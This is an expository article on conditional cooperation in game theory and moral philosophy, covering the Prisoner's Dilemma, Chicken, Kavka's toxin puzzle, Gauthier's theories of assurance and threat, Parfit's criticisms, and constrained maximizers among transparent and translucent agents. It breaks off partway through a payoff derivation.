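# Conditional cooperation between agents who can inspect each other's decision functions

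## The Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the two problems of conditional cooperation

In game theory and moral philosophy, conditional cooperation means cooperating only with partners who meet some test, usually that they would cooperate in return. The subject grew out of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two agents who each do what is best for themselves both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists usually assume that each player chooses without knowing how the other decides. The philosopher David Gauthier, and game theorists who study contests between computer programs, dropped that assumption and asked what happens when each agent can learn, wholly or partly, how the other decides and can base its own choice on what it learns.

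### The two games

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles like the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the name and the prison story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a prosecutor who holds two bank robbers in separate cells. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they both get early parole, and if both stay silent, they both get token sentences on a firearms charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

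The game has four payoffs. A player gets the temptation T for defecting alone, the reward R if both cooperate, the punishment P if both defect, and the sucker's payoff S for cooperating alone. Any numbers with T > R > P > S will do; let T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. Each cell gives Row's payoff first, then Column's.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
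| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. One act strictly dominates another when it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, and in this game defection strictly dominates cooperation for both players. Row needs to know only her own payoffs to see this. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) point out in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation* that greed favours defection because T is more than R, and fear favours it because P is more than S. A player who acts on greed by defecting against a cooperating partner exploits that partner.

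A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player can gain by changing only her own choice. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, mutual defection, where a player who switches to cooperation alone falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is better for both players, but either can move from 2 to 3 by defecting alone.

In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each must either swerve, which counts as cooperating, or go straight.

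| Chicken | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Row goes straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that the two lowest payoffs have changed places, so mutual defection (the crash) is now worse than cooperating alone. As a result, defection is no longer dominant. Each driver does best to go straight if they expect the other to swerve, and to swerve if they expect the other to go straight. The game therefore has two equilibria in pure strategies, meaning strategies without randomising. In each, one driver goes straight and gets 3 while the other swerves and gets 1, so the drivers prefer different equilibria (see the glossary entry *Game of Chicken*).

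Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both drivers randomise. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving has an average payoff of 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, and going straight has an average payoff of 3q. These are equal at q = 1/2, so each driver swerves half the time and has an expected payoff of 1.5, and they crash in one meeting out of four. Both would do better if both always swerved, but that outcome is unstable, as mutual cooperation is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The probability of a crash depends on how bad it is. *Game of Chicken* sets the crash payoff at −100, against 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser and 0 if both swerve, so each driver goes straight only one time in a hundred.

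### Acts and decision functions

The players in both tables choose acts. A decision function is the rule that determines what an agent does given its information, including what it has learned about its partner's rule. If an agent learns nothing about its partner before acting, choosing a rule hardly differs from choosing an act, because the rule has no input to vary with and can only be "cooperate", "defect" or a lottery between them. An agent that can read its partner's rule has many more rules available. It can, for example, be a conditional cooperator, an agent that cooperates only if its partner's decision function meets some test.

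A rule's payoff now depends on who can read it. A defector gets 3 against an unconditional cooperator, but only 1 against a conditional cooperator that reads its rule correctly. Two conditional cooperators that pass each other's test get 2 each. This does not refute the dominance argument, which compares acts while holding the partner's act fixed. But when rules are readable, changing an agent's rule can change its partner's act.

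According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore argue that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of a true Prisoner's Dilemma, so the problem of getting rational players to cooperate in one has no solution. They are right if the players choose only between cooperating and defecting. But agents who choose decision rules that other agents can read are playing a different game with the same payoffs, and that game can have cooperative equilibria.

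Conditional rules also create difficulties that the table of acts does not have. Suppose Row's rule is "do what Column does" and Column's rule is "do the opposite of what Row does". No pair of acts satisfies both rules. If each rule is "do what the other does", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rules, which don't determine which will occur. Anyone who sets up a program game, in which each player submits a program that receives the other's source code, has to deal with such cases. A visible intention is also different from a readable decision function. Gauthier's "transparent" agents cannot hide their intentions, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions why anyone should expect an agent to carry out an intention that it would gain by dropping.

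### Moving in turn

Moving one after the other does not by itself solve the problem, even though the second player can respond to an act already done. The Scottish philosopher David Hume described such a case in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), two centuries before Flood and Dresher. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit from working together on both days, but neither has any kindness for the other, and each knows it. The farmer whose corn ripens tomorrow does not help today because he expects no return, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

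With the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the farmer who must decide today (the helper) first works out what the farmer who may repay him tomorrow (the neighbour) will do. A neighbour who has received help gets 3 by staying at home and 2 by repaying it. One who has received none gets 1 by staying at home and 0 by helping. The neighbour therefore stays at home in either case. The helper foresees this, expects 0 from helping and 1 from staying at home, and so stays at home too.

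The neighbour can observe the helper's act before choosing, so he has four possible decision functions, and the whole game fits in one table. The helper's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Always help | Never help | Do the same | Do the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper helps | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Helper stays at home | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |

If the neighbour will do the same as the helper, the helper should help, because helping yields 2 instead of 1. But if the helper helps, the neighbour gets 3 from "never help" and only 2 from "do the same". Moving in turn therefore makes a good decision function available to the neighbour but gives him no reason to keep it. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one Hume described, in which the helper does not help today and the neighbour never helps.

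Real people cooperate more than the backward argument predicts. *Explaining cooperation in the finitely repeated simultaneous and sequential prisoner's dilemma game* (Dijkstra and van Assen, 2016) cites several experiments in which players cooperated more when they moved in turn than when they moved simultaneously, and one that did not find this difference. In the paper's model, some people value mutual cooperation above successful cheating, and seeing a partner's move helps them to recognise one another. Such people do not have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the experiments do not refute the backward argument for agents who do have those payoffs.

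Hume's remedy was the promise, by which a speaker accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he fails to perform. Reputation and repeated play can sustain cooperation without agents reading each other's decision functions, because the prospect of later dealings makes it worthwhile to cooperate now. This does not work for agents who meet only once and whose conduct no one else will hear of.

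### Assurance and prediction

Two separate problems can stop agents like these from cooperating. The assurance problem is how to give a partner good reason to believe that one will do what one has promised or threatened. The prediction problem is how to find out what a partner would do, and so whether cooperating with it is worth the risk.

Hume's farmers cannot cooperate because the neighbour has no way to commit himself to repaying help. The helper already predicts correctly that he would not be repaid, so a better prediction would change nothing. Hume held that people without social conventions could not bind themselves to one another "even tho' they could perceive each other's thoughts by intuition", because a promise expresses a resolution, and a resolution alone creates no new motive to perform. A helper who could read his neighbour's mind might find a sincere resolution to repay him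 and still have no reason to rely on it lasting.

The prediction problem can also remain after the assurance problem is solved. Suppose a farmer has bound herself to repay help, and everyone knows it. When it is her turn to go first, she still has to judge which neighbours would repay her. If she trusts a cheat she gets 0 instead of 1, and if she turns away an honest neighbour she gets 1 instead of 2. In Chicken, leaving the prediction problem unsolved can be fatal. A driver whose steering wheel is visibly locked has given perfect assurance that she will go straight, but she crashes if the other driver's wheel is locked too.

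One inspection can deal with both problems, but only in one direction. When Column reads Row's decision function and Row cannot change it afterwards, Column can predict what Row will do and Row has given him her assurance, but Row still knows nothing about Column.

The word "assurance" has another use in game theory, which can cause confusion. The "assurance game" is another name for the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both Nash equilibria. Sharing a stag is the best outcome for both hunters, so a hunter's only reason to hunt hare is doubt about the partner. Dijkstra and van Assen accordingly use "assurance problem" for a player's uncertainty about whether a partner prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, which is a problem of prediction in the terms just defined.

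According to *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), a conference paper on argumentation, all the standard solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma, including Gauthier's, lead in practice to assurance games, where coordination is still difficult. That claim is too strong for agents who read each other without error. A conditional cooperator who recognises a defector defects and gets 1, the same as another defector would have got, so it runs no risk. The comparison with the stag hunt, an assurance game, is fair when agents can misread each other.

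### When the risk is worth taking

How sure of a partner does an agent have to be? In the simplest case, the partner mirrors Row's choice with probability p and otherwise defects. If Row cooperates, she expects pR + (1 − p)S. If she defects, the partner defects either way, and she gets P. Cooperating pays when

p > (P − S) / (R − S),

which with the payoffs above is 1/2. The threshold rises with the cost of misplaced trust: if cooperating alone paid −2 instead of 0, Row would need p above 3/4. The temptation T does not appear in it, because Row never gets the chance to exploit a partner of this kind. T matters to the partner's side of the affair, since it is what he gives up by keeping faith.

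Raub and colleagues derive the same threshold for the Trust Game, a simpler relative of the farmers' case in which one player decides whether to trust and the other decides whether to honour the trust. They warn that a trusted player who cares only about his payoff, and who will never meet his partner again, gains by abusing the trust, so he would break even a promise to honour it with some small probability. For such a player p is zero, and the threshold is useless until someone has solved the assurance problem.

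The calculation also fails when the partner's choice does not depend on Row's. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p whatever Row does. Cooperating then brings Row 2p, and defecting brings her 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by 1 however likely the partner is to cooperate. Row has to estimate the chance that her partner would answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. A partner's long record of cooperating is weak evidence of this unless it includes meetings with defectors.

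Correlated choices are harder to judge. Two agents who think alike may tend to choose alike even though neither choice influences the other. If their acts match with probability r, Row's expected payoff is 2r given that she cooperates and 3(1 − r) + r = 3 − 2r given that she defects. Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when r is above 3/4. This threshold is higher than 1/2 because a mismatch now gives a defecting Row the full temptation payoff. Evidential decision theorists, who weigh an act by what it indicates, take the higher expected payoff as a reason to cooperate. Causal decision theorists count only what an act brings about, and reply that Row gains by defecting whatever the other agent does. Both views have committed defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

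Suppose an agent is choosing its decision function, and its partner will read that function before acting. The agent does not need to settle this dispute, because its choice does affect what the partner does. But the partner has finished reading by the time the agent acts, so if the agent is still free to change its mind, it can get 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

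## When a promise or a threat can be believed

An agent that deliberates at the moment of action can drop an intention that its partner has already read. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates this with a new version of Hume's story about two farmers. The neighbour is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, where nobody will hear how he behaved. As in Hume's story, he would gain by not repaying help (3 instead of 2), so the other farmer does not help him and both get 1.

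Lying would not solve the neighbour's problem, because Gauthier supposes that the neighbour is a poor deceiver and that the helper is a good judge of sincerity. Only a sincere assurance will work. To give one, the neighbour must intend to repay the help and believe that he will. But he knows that he does what he has most reason to do, and that tomorrow he will have most reason to stay at home. So he cannot give the assurance, even though giving and keeping it would be worth 2 to him instead of 1.

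Threats have a similar problem. In another of Gauthier's stories, two farms share a long lane to the public road, one a short way beyond the other. The far farmer proposes to stop helping with the upkeep, since the near farmer needs the lane and would maintain it alone if he had to. The near farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin if the far farmer stops. Suppose the near farmer gets 10 if they share the work, 6 if he does it alone and 0 if nobody does it. If the far farmer ignores the threat, carrying it out leaves the near farmer with 0 instead of 6. The far farmer can work this out, so he stops helping.

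Keeping the promise or carrying out the threat would leave whoever made it worse off. The neighbour has to make that choice if his promise works, but the near farmer has to make it only if his threat fails.

### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described the difficulty for nuclear retaliation in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). His *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) presents a simpler case, with no enemy or partner. A billionaire offers an agent a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning. She is then free to change her mind and keep the money.

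The agent cannot earn the money by intending to drink while planning not to, because someone who plans not to drink does not intend to drink, and the scanner would show it. She would gladly be ill for a day to earn a million dollars, so she considers really drinking the toxin. But by tomorrow afternoon the money will already be in her account or it will not, and drinking will only make her ill for a day. She knows this tonight, so she cannot form the intention.

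Kavka's explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than commands that people give themselves. The agent has strong reasons to intend to drink but none to drink, and only reasons for drinking could support the intention. In the same way, nobody can believe something just because believing it would benefit them.

The scanner solves the billionaire's prediction problem as far as the agent's present intention goes, but the agent still fails. She doesn't need to deceive anyone, and nobody suffers if she doesn't drink the toxin, so neither honesty nor fairness gives her a reason to drink it. The case therefore isolates the assurance problem.

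### Contracts, hostages and delegation

The agent's son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she give herself an extra reason to drink. She could sign an agreement to give everything she owns to her least favourite political party if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. The billionaire's contract rules out such arrangements and hypnosis. People making ordinary promises and threats can use these methods, but each method has its own requirements.

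A contract changes the payoffs. The neighbour gains 1 by not repaying, so a penalty of more than 1 is enough if a court is certain to impose it. If the court would impose it only half the time, the penalty has to be more than 2. The court must also be able to find out whether he helped, and to enforce the penalty against him in Florida.

Contracts are less reliable for threats. Suppose the near farmer signs a bond that forfeits 7 to a charity if he goes on maintaining the lane after the far farmer has refused to help. Maintaining it would then leave him with −1, and letting it go to ruin would leave him with 0, so he seems to have a reason to carry out the threat. But the charity gets nothing if he lets the lane go to ruin, so both would be better off if he paid it 3 to cancel the bond. A far farmer who foresees this bargain can ignore the threat. The bond works only if the charity would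 refuse to bargain, and Kavka's strategist likewise specifies a promise to someone who would not later release the agent from it. The neighbour's contract with the helper is safer because the helper would lose 2 by giving up the repayment and the neighbour would gain only 1, so no payment would make them both agree to cancel.

A hostage is something a promiser hands over in advance and loses if he breaks his word. The neighbour might leave his plough with the helper. This works only if the neighbour values the plough at more than the 1 he would gain by cheating, and the helper is willing to return it once the neighbour has repaid the help. If the helper could use a second plough, the neighbour needs an assurance that he will get his back. A family portrait would make a better hostage, because the neighbour would hate to lose it and the helper has no use for it.

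Delegating a threat to a device removes the choice of whether to carry it out. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, imagines a leader who puts on an irremovable exoskeleton that will force his finger onto the retaliation button if an enemy attacks. The leader does not choose to retaliate, so only putting on the exoskeleton has to be rational. The enemy must know about the device before deciding whether to attack, and the device must recognise attacks reliably, since nobody can stop it if it makes a mistake.

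Handing the decision to another person may only give that person the same problem. In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a hitman hired to kill his client if she doesn't drink the toxin would have to act when it was too late to make her drink, so he needs a reason of his own to kill her. A program that plays on its owner's behalf needs no such reason, and will follow through as long as the owner cannot replace it. If two agents can threaten each other, though, such commitment devices may start a race to commit first.

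### Gauthier's first solution

Commitment devices cost money, and often none is available. Gauthier wanted to show that an agent who reasons correctly could do without them. In a 1984 paper on nuclear deterrence, he proposed assessing the intention first and then the act. As MacIntosh summarises the view, it is rational to form an intention if doing so maximises the agent's expected payoff, taking into account how it affects what other people do, and it is rational to carry out the intention if it was rational to form it.

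On this view the neighbour can promise. Intending to repay brings him 2 instead of 1, so it is rational to form that intention, and therefore rational to repay. The near farmer can threaten as well. Suppose a sincere threat has a 90% chance of keeping the far farmer at work. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is better than the 6 he gets by maintaining the lane alone. Any chance of success above 60% would make the threat the better choice. If the threat fails, he should let the lane go to ruin and get 0, even though he could still get 6 by maintaining it himself.

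In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (Lewis, 1984), the philosopher David Lewis argued that it may be right to form the intention to retaliate but wrong to retaliate. Gauthier had called it inconsistent to accept a policy of deterrence while rejecting the acts that the policy requires. Lewis replied that forming an intention and later acting on it are different things, so he could approve of one and condemn the other without contradicting himself.

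The same reply applies to a criticism of the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1966 that being fully rational, or seeming so, is not always an advantage in deterrence. Zagare (2023) takes Schelling to mean that it is rational to be irrational, and treats this as logically inconsistent. The claim need not be inconsistent if making oneself irrational and then acting irrationally are separate acts.

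Lewis is right about the logic. But if the near farmer agrees that ruining the lane would be irrational, and expects to be rational when the time comes, he cannot simply decide to ruin it. He needs to give himself the intention in some way other than by deliberating. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour similarly thought Gauthier's argument sensible only if a prior commitment guarantees that the threatener will carry out the threat.

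### Why Gauthier changed his mind about threats

By 1994 Gauthier had come to think he had been wrong about threats. The near farmer threatened because he expected to do better that way, and when the threat fails, he learns that he has done worse. If he carries it out anyway, Gauthier argued, he is disregarding what he has learned. The neighbour is in a different position when he has to repay the help he received, because his promise worked as he intended.

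Gauthier's new account begins with ways of deliberating. A way of deliberating is rational if using it makes the agent's life go as well as possible, and this includes the benefit of being able to do things, such as giving sincere assurances, that would otherwise be impossible. From this he derives a test for an agent who has committed himself and now has to act:

1. Find the best act that is "intentionally compatible" with the commitment, which means that the agent could still have made the commitment while intending that act. Estimate how well life will go if he does it.
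2. Estimate how well life would have gone if he had never committed himself.
3. If the first estimate is at least as high as the second, keep the commitment. If it is lower, the commitment has turned out to be foolish, and the agent should do whatever is best from now on.

The neighbour's promise passes the test. He could not have promised sincerely while intending not to repay, so repaying is the only act compatible with a sincere promise. Repaying gives him 2, which is more than the 1 he would have had without the promise. The 3 he could get by cheating does not count in this comparison. The near farmer's threat fails the test, because ruining the lane gives him 0, which is less than the 6 he would have had without the threat. He knows this in advance, so he cannot make the threat sincerely.

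The comparison is deliberately with no commitment rather than with the best possible commitment. Suppose a buyer offers $100 for something that the seller would have sold for $50. If the object is worth $100 to the buyer, he has to pay, even though he should have offered less. Otherwise no seller could trust a buyer who might later decide that he had offered too much. But suppose someone unconditionally promises to meet a friend, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. He would have done better to promise nothing, so he may break the promise if breaking it causes the friend only a minor inconvenience.

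Gauthier concludes that Kavka's agent should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. He asks doubters to imagine that she could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that will release the toxin in the morning. If the billionaire accepted this as evidence of her intention, the night on the couch would be worth enduring for a million dollars. Gauthier argues that it is then surely rational for her just to make up her mind to drink, and avoid the unpleasant night. This shows how much being able to make up her mind would be worth to her, but not that she should drink the toxin when the time comes, because on the couch she has no choice.

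The 1994 test also rules out some promises. In one example, Gauthier supposes that he gets 5 if nobody helps anybody. If his partner helps and he returns the help, he has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0, and he learns which before he has to act. Promising to return the help has an expected value of 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than 5. But if he is unlucky, keeping the promise would be irrational, because it gives him 0 instead of the 5 he would have had without making it. The most he can sincerely promise is to return the help if he is lucky. His partner gets 10 if Gauthier returns the help, 0 if he does not, and 9 if neither helps. The conditional promise is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8 to the partner, who therefore refuses it.

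| | Never commits | Keeps the commitment | Breaks it | 1984 view | 1994 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour, after receiving help | 1 | 2 | 3 | Keep | Keep |
| Near farmer, after his threat fails | 6 | 0 | 6 | Keep | Break |
| Risky promise, after bad luck | 5 | 0 | 10 | Keep | Break |

To recover some of these lost opportunities, Gauthier allows agents to commit to policies. A firm may adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. When it has to retaliate at a loss, it compares its position with what it would have been without the policy. The policy may still have left it better off, because it may have deterred many other price cuts. Suppose the near farmer has ten such disputes and his threats work in nine of them. He gets 90 in all if he carries out the threat that fails, against 60 if he had never made threats, so carrying it out is rational by the 1994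 test. But if he would lose 1,000 by carrying it out, the policy would have left him far worse off than having none, and he could not sincerely include such a threat in it. Gauthier calls threats of this kind "apocalyptic". Nuclear retaliation, the subject of his 1984 paper, is the obvious example.

I find it hard to see why a failed threat should discredit the decision to make it.

 

Losing a bet does not show that it was a bad one. MacIntosh makes a similar point on behalf of the 1984 view, whose followers carry out a failed threat as long as they still think they were right about the odds. He adds that the 1994 view protects an agent from an unlikely disaster but exposes it to a likely one, since an enemy may well attack a country that cannot threaten to retaliate. In the lane example, an agent who follows the 1994 view gives up an expected 9 for a certain 6.

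### Parfit's desert island

The British philosopher Derek Parfit objected to both versions. His *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes two people on a desert island who can read each other's dispositions. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who carries out his threats however bad the result is for him, and tries to enslave the other by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. She protects herself by becoming a threat-ignorer, who will not give in to threats, because he can see that threatening her is pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both to pieces unless she gives him a coconut.

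If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, she should refuse and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion. He later held that acting on a disposition is rational only if the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. On this view, she can rationally hand over the coconut.

Parfit then changed the story. Suppose she would have died some time ago if she had not become a threat-ignorer, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so she will soon be free if she gives up the coconut. Her disposition has still done her more good than harm, so Gauthier's revised principle implies that she should refuse and die. The 1994 test gives the same result if she treats ignoring threats as a policy and compares dying now with never having had the policy.

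Gauthier has a reply to this version. In a footnote to *Assure and Threaten*, he allows an agent to change his mind if the situation differs significantly from what he reasonably expected, and a rescue party might well count. But this reply makes commitments less dependable, because a partner has to guess which surprises the agent will regard as significant.

Parfit considers a simpler repair, on which acting on a disposition is rational only if having it is good for the agent at the time. The threat-ignorer can then rationally give up the coconut. But the neighbour can also rationally break his promise once he has been helped with his harvest, because being trustworthy was good for him only until he received that help. The repair therefore no longer supports keeping the promise that Gauthier most wanted to defend.

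Parfit also thinks that a useful disposition can lead to acts that nobody would call rational. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats have become useless. While he is drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that such crazy acts help to convince the robber, and so are rational by anyone's standard. Parfit therefore stipulates that seeing the man take the drug is enough to convince the robber. In that case, burning the manuscripts does no good, but it still results from a disposition that is good for the man to have, so Gauthier has to call it rational.

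This is a serious objection to the claim that every act is as rational as the disposition behind it. It is less damaging to the 1994 account, which is about what an agent may choose by deliberating, because a man who burns what he wants to keep is hardly choosing that way. Gauthier could say that his theory is about commitments that an agent understands and keeps on purpose.

Gauthier would still have to answer Parfit's other main argument, which concerns belief. Gauthier argues that people do better if they accept his view of rationality. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful but false. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only those who wear pink bow ties act rationally, they would have a practical reason to acquire the belief but no evidence that it was true. Gauthier himself granted that a demon could make it worthwhile to hold false beliefs about rationality. His best answer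 is that the only standard for rational action comparable to truth is how well a way of deliberating serves the agent's aim. Parfit denies that usefulness makes reasoning rational, because even crazy reasoning may be in a person's interests.

Much of this dispute does not matter to the helper, who wants to know whether the neighbour will come tomorrow. A neighbour who will come is just as useful even if coming is irrational. The dispute does matter to the neighbour if he does only what he believes to be rational. If he concludes that repaying help would be irrational, he may need drugs or hypnosis to become trustworthy, and Parfit agrees that such methods have disadvantages.

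### Changing what one wants

MacIntosh thinks that neither of Gauthier's theories would get the neighbour to repay the helper. The neighbour forms the intention to repay because it will lead the helper to help him. Once he has been helped, an intention not to repay would serve his aims better. His aims have not changed, so if intentions are judged by how well they serve those aims, he should switch to not repaying. The helper foresees this and stays at home, as before. MacIntosh calls this the reversion problem.

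Gauthier replied in a letter that an agent who reverted would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because other people would know that his commitments were empty. MacIntosh agreed, but doubted that an agent could avoid reverting while keeping the same aims. They disagree about when an agent may reassess his way of deliberating. Gauthier assesses it by its effect on a whole life, so the 1994 test forbids the switch, because the neighbour could not have promised while intending to switch. But if the neighbour may ask tomorrow which way of deliberating would be best from then on, he will choose one that lets him stay at home. Gauthier's rule is stable for someone who follows it, but it gives someone who has begun to doubt it no forward-looking reason to keep following it.

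MacIntosh also claims that the 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose a leader could prevent an attack by having himself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. Under the theory, he should do it because it would make his life go better. According to MacIntosh, the theory also implies that he shouldn't, because he would acquire an intention that is irrational by the theory's own standards. This objection is weaker, because the theory implies that the leader can't form the intention by deliberating, but it doesn't follow that he is forbidden to acquire it by other means. Lewis and Parfit both think one can consistently cause oneself to have an intention that would be irrational to carry out.

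His own solution is for the agent to change his preferences before committing himself. A leader who wants to minimise harm comes to want to minimise all harm except the harm of retaliating against an enemy he had to threaten. He can then intend to retaliate, because he would want to after an attack. The change serves his old preferences by making an attack less likely, and he has no reason to change back, since that would frustrate his new ones. Similarly, if the neighbour comes to value keeping his word at more than 1, cheating is worth less than 2 to him and he will repay. Kavka had allowed for something like this when he remarked that the toxin agent might succeed if she took pride in never breaking a promise to herself.

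The neighbour no longer has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so MacIntosh gets cooperation by changing the game, much as a contract does. It is less clear that anyone can change preferences in this way. MacIntosh argues that a fully rational agent's desires would change automatically whenever the change served them, as beliefs change in response to evidence. But evidence for a belief bears on whether it is true, whereas the usefulness of a desire does not make its object more attractive. MacIntosh's agent therefore seems to face the same difficulty as the toxin agent, who has an excellent reason to want to drink the toxin but finds nothing attractive about drinking it.

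In a footnote, Lewis raised the further doubt that if an agent implants a desire that does not fit with the rest of his desires, acting on it is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies that one desire but does not serve his desires as a whole. MacIntosh allows the new preferences to change again if another change would serve them better, so a partner who reads them today must also consider whether they might change before the agent acts.

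### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended commitment in a way closer to Gauthier's. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he distinguished resolute choosers from sophisticated ones. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want to do later and rejects any plan he would abandon. If the neighbour is sophisticated, he sees that he would not repay help, so he does not promise to. A resolute chooser settles on the best plan and carries it out, even at a point where he would have chosen differently without a plan.

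With the farmers' payoffs, the resolute neighbour gets 2 and the sophisticated one gets 1. A sophisticated neighbour could buy a contract to bind himself, but if it cost 0.5 he would still get only 1.5. Even on the second day, when he has to repay, the resolute neighbour is better off than if he had been sophisticated from the start, which answers the complaint that he is sacrificing his later self to his earlier one. The comparison does not justify carrying out a failed threat, because the near farmer would get 0 by doing so and would have had 6 without threatening. It therefore supports the same division between ordinary promises and failed threats as Gauthier's 1994 test.

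Critics can reply that on the second day the neighbour is choosing between 2 and 3, and that how he came to face this choice no longer matters. McClennen rejects the assumption behind this reply, that a rational agent should treat every later choice as the start of a new problem. A neighbour who also rejects it can promise sincerely without the contract, hostage or change of preferences he would otherwise need, but the helper must still be able to tell him from a neighbour who will reconsider the next day.

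## Why an agent might choose to be a conditional cooperator

Suppose an agent could choose a permanent disposition and would then act on it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that a rational agent would choose to cooperate with others who cooperate, even when cheating would bring more. Parfit and others deny that it would be rational to act on this disposition when the time came. Whether the disposition is worth having is a separate question, which depends on how well agents can detect one another's dispositions and on what the other agents are like.

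### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the highest expected payoff. A constrained maximizer estimates how likely her partner is to cooperate and uses this to work out her own expected payoff from cooperating. She cooperates if that payoff is higher than what she would get if nobody cooperated, even if she could get more by cheating. Gauthier's full definition also requires the terms of cooperation to be roughly fair. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff, 1993) omits this requirement for simple cases like the Prisoner's Dilemma, where any adequate rule of bargaining would recommend mutual cooperation.

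Take the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 again, and suppose the partner cooperates with probability x. A constrained maximizer expects 2x from cooperating and compares it with 1, the payoff of mutual defection, so she cooperates when x is above 1/2. A straightforward maximizer defects whatever x is, because defection is dominant. If the constrained maximizer knows that her partner will defect, she defects too, so nobody whom she reads correctly can exploit her.

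### Transparent agents

Gauthier first supposes that everyone can see everyone else's disposition. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers among the partners an agent might meet. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 from every meeting, because constrained maximizers recognise him and defect. A constrained maximizer gets 2 from other constrained maximizers and 1 from everyone else, for an average of 1 + r. If one partner in ten is constrained, she averages 1.1 and he gets 1. She never does worse than he does, and she does better whenever r is above zero.

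Gauthier set this argument against another that seems to favour straightforward maximization but wrongly assumes that partners are equally likely to cooperate with both kinds of agent. If that probability is x, a straightforward maximizer gets 3 from partners who cooperate and a constrained maximizer gets 2, while both get 1 from the others, so the straightforward maximizer's expected payoff is higher by x. But transparent partners who would cooperate with a constrained maximizer would defect against a straightforward one, so the probability that they cooperate with a straightforward maximizer is zero.

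Gauthier's own argument also has a gap. Mintoff and several earlier critics noticed that two constrained maximizers who read each other perfectly might still not cooperate. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, and each knows this about the other, but neither yet has a reason to expect cooperation.

 They may both wait, like two people holding a door for each other.

One repair is to define a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximizer. Two of them will then cooperate, but the definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested that they look for a different property, such as readiness to return cooperation when moving second, which in Hume's story is the readiness to repay help already received. An agent can have or lack this readiness whatever test she applies to strangers, so the definition is no longer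 circular. Constrained maximizers would have this readiness, cooperate with others who have it, and defect against the rest.

The philosopher Peter Danielson kept the self-referring test and wrote it as a line of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. An agent passes if its program contains a commitment to cooperate with any partner that passes the same test. According to Mintoff, Holly Smith rejected a very similar proposal of Danielson's as circular. But a program can search its partner's code for a particular line, and Danielson could show that his rules were coherent by running them. Other rules do loop when paired and have to be written differently.

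### Translucent agents

People are not transparent, so Gauthier also considered translucent agents, whose dispositions others can read with better than chance accuracy but not with certainty. Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward one mistakes him for another constrained maximizer and he exploits her. Gauthier's payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 are the ones used so far divided by 3, so we can keep using the whole numbers.

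Everyone starts from the 1 that mutual defection would bring. A constrained maximizer meets another with probability r, and with probability p they each gain 1 by cooperating. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − r, and with probability q she loses 1 to him. Her expected payoff is therefore

1 + rp − (1 − r)q.

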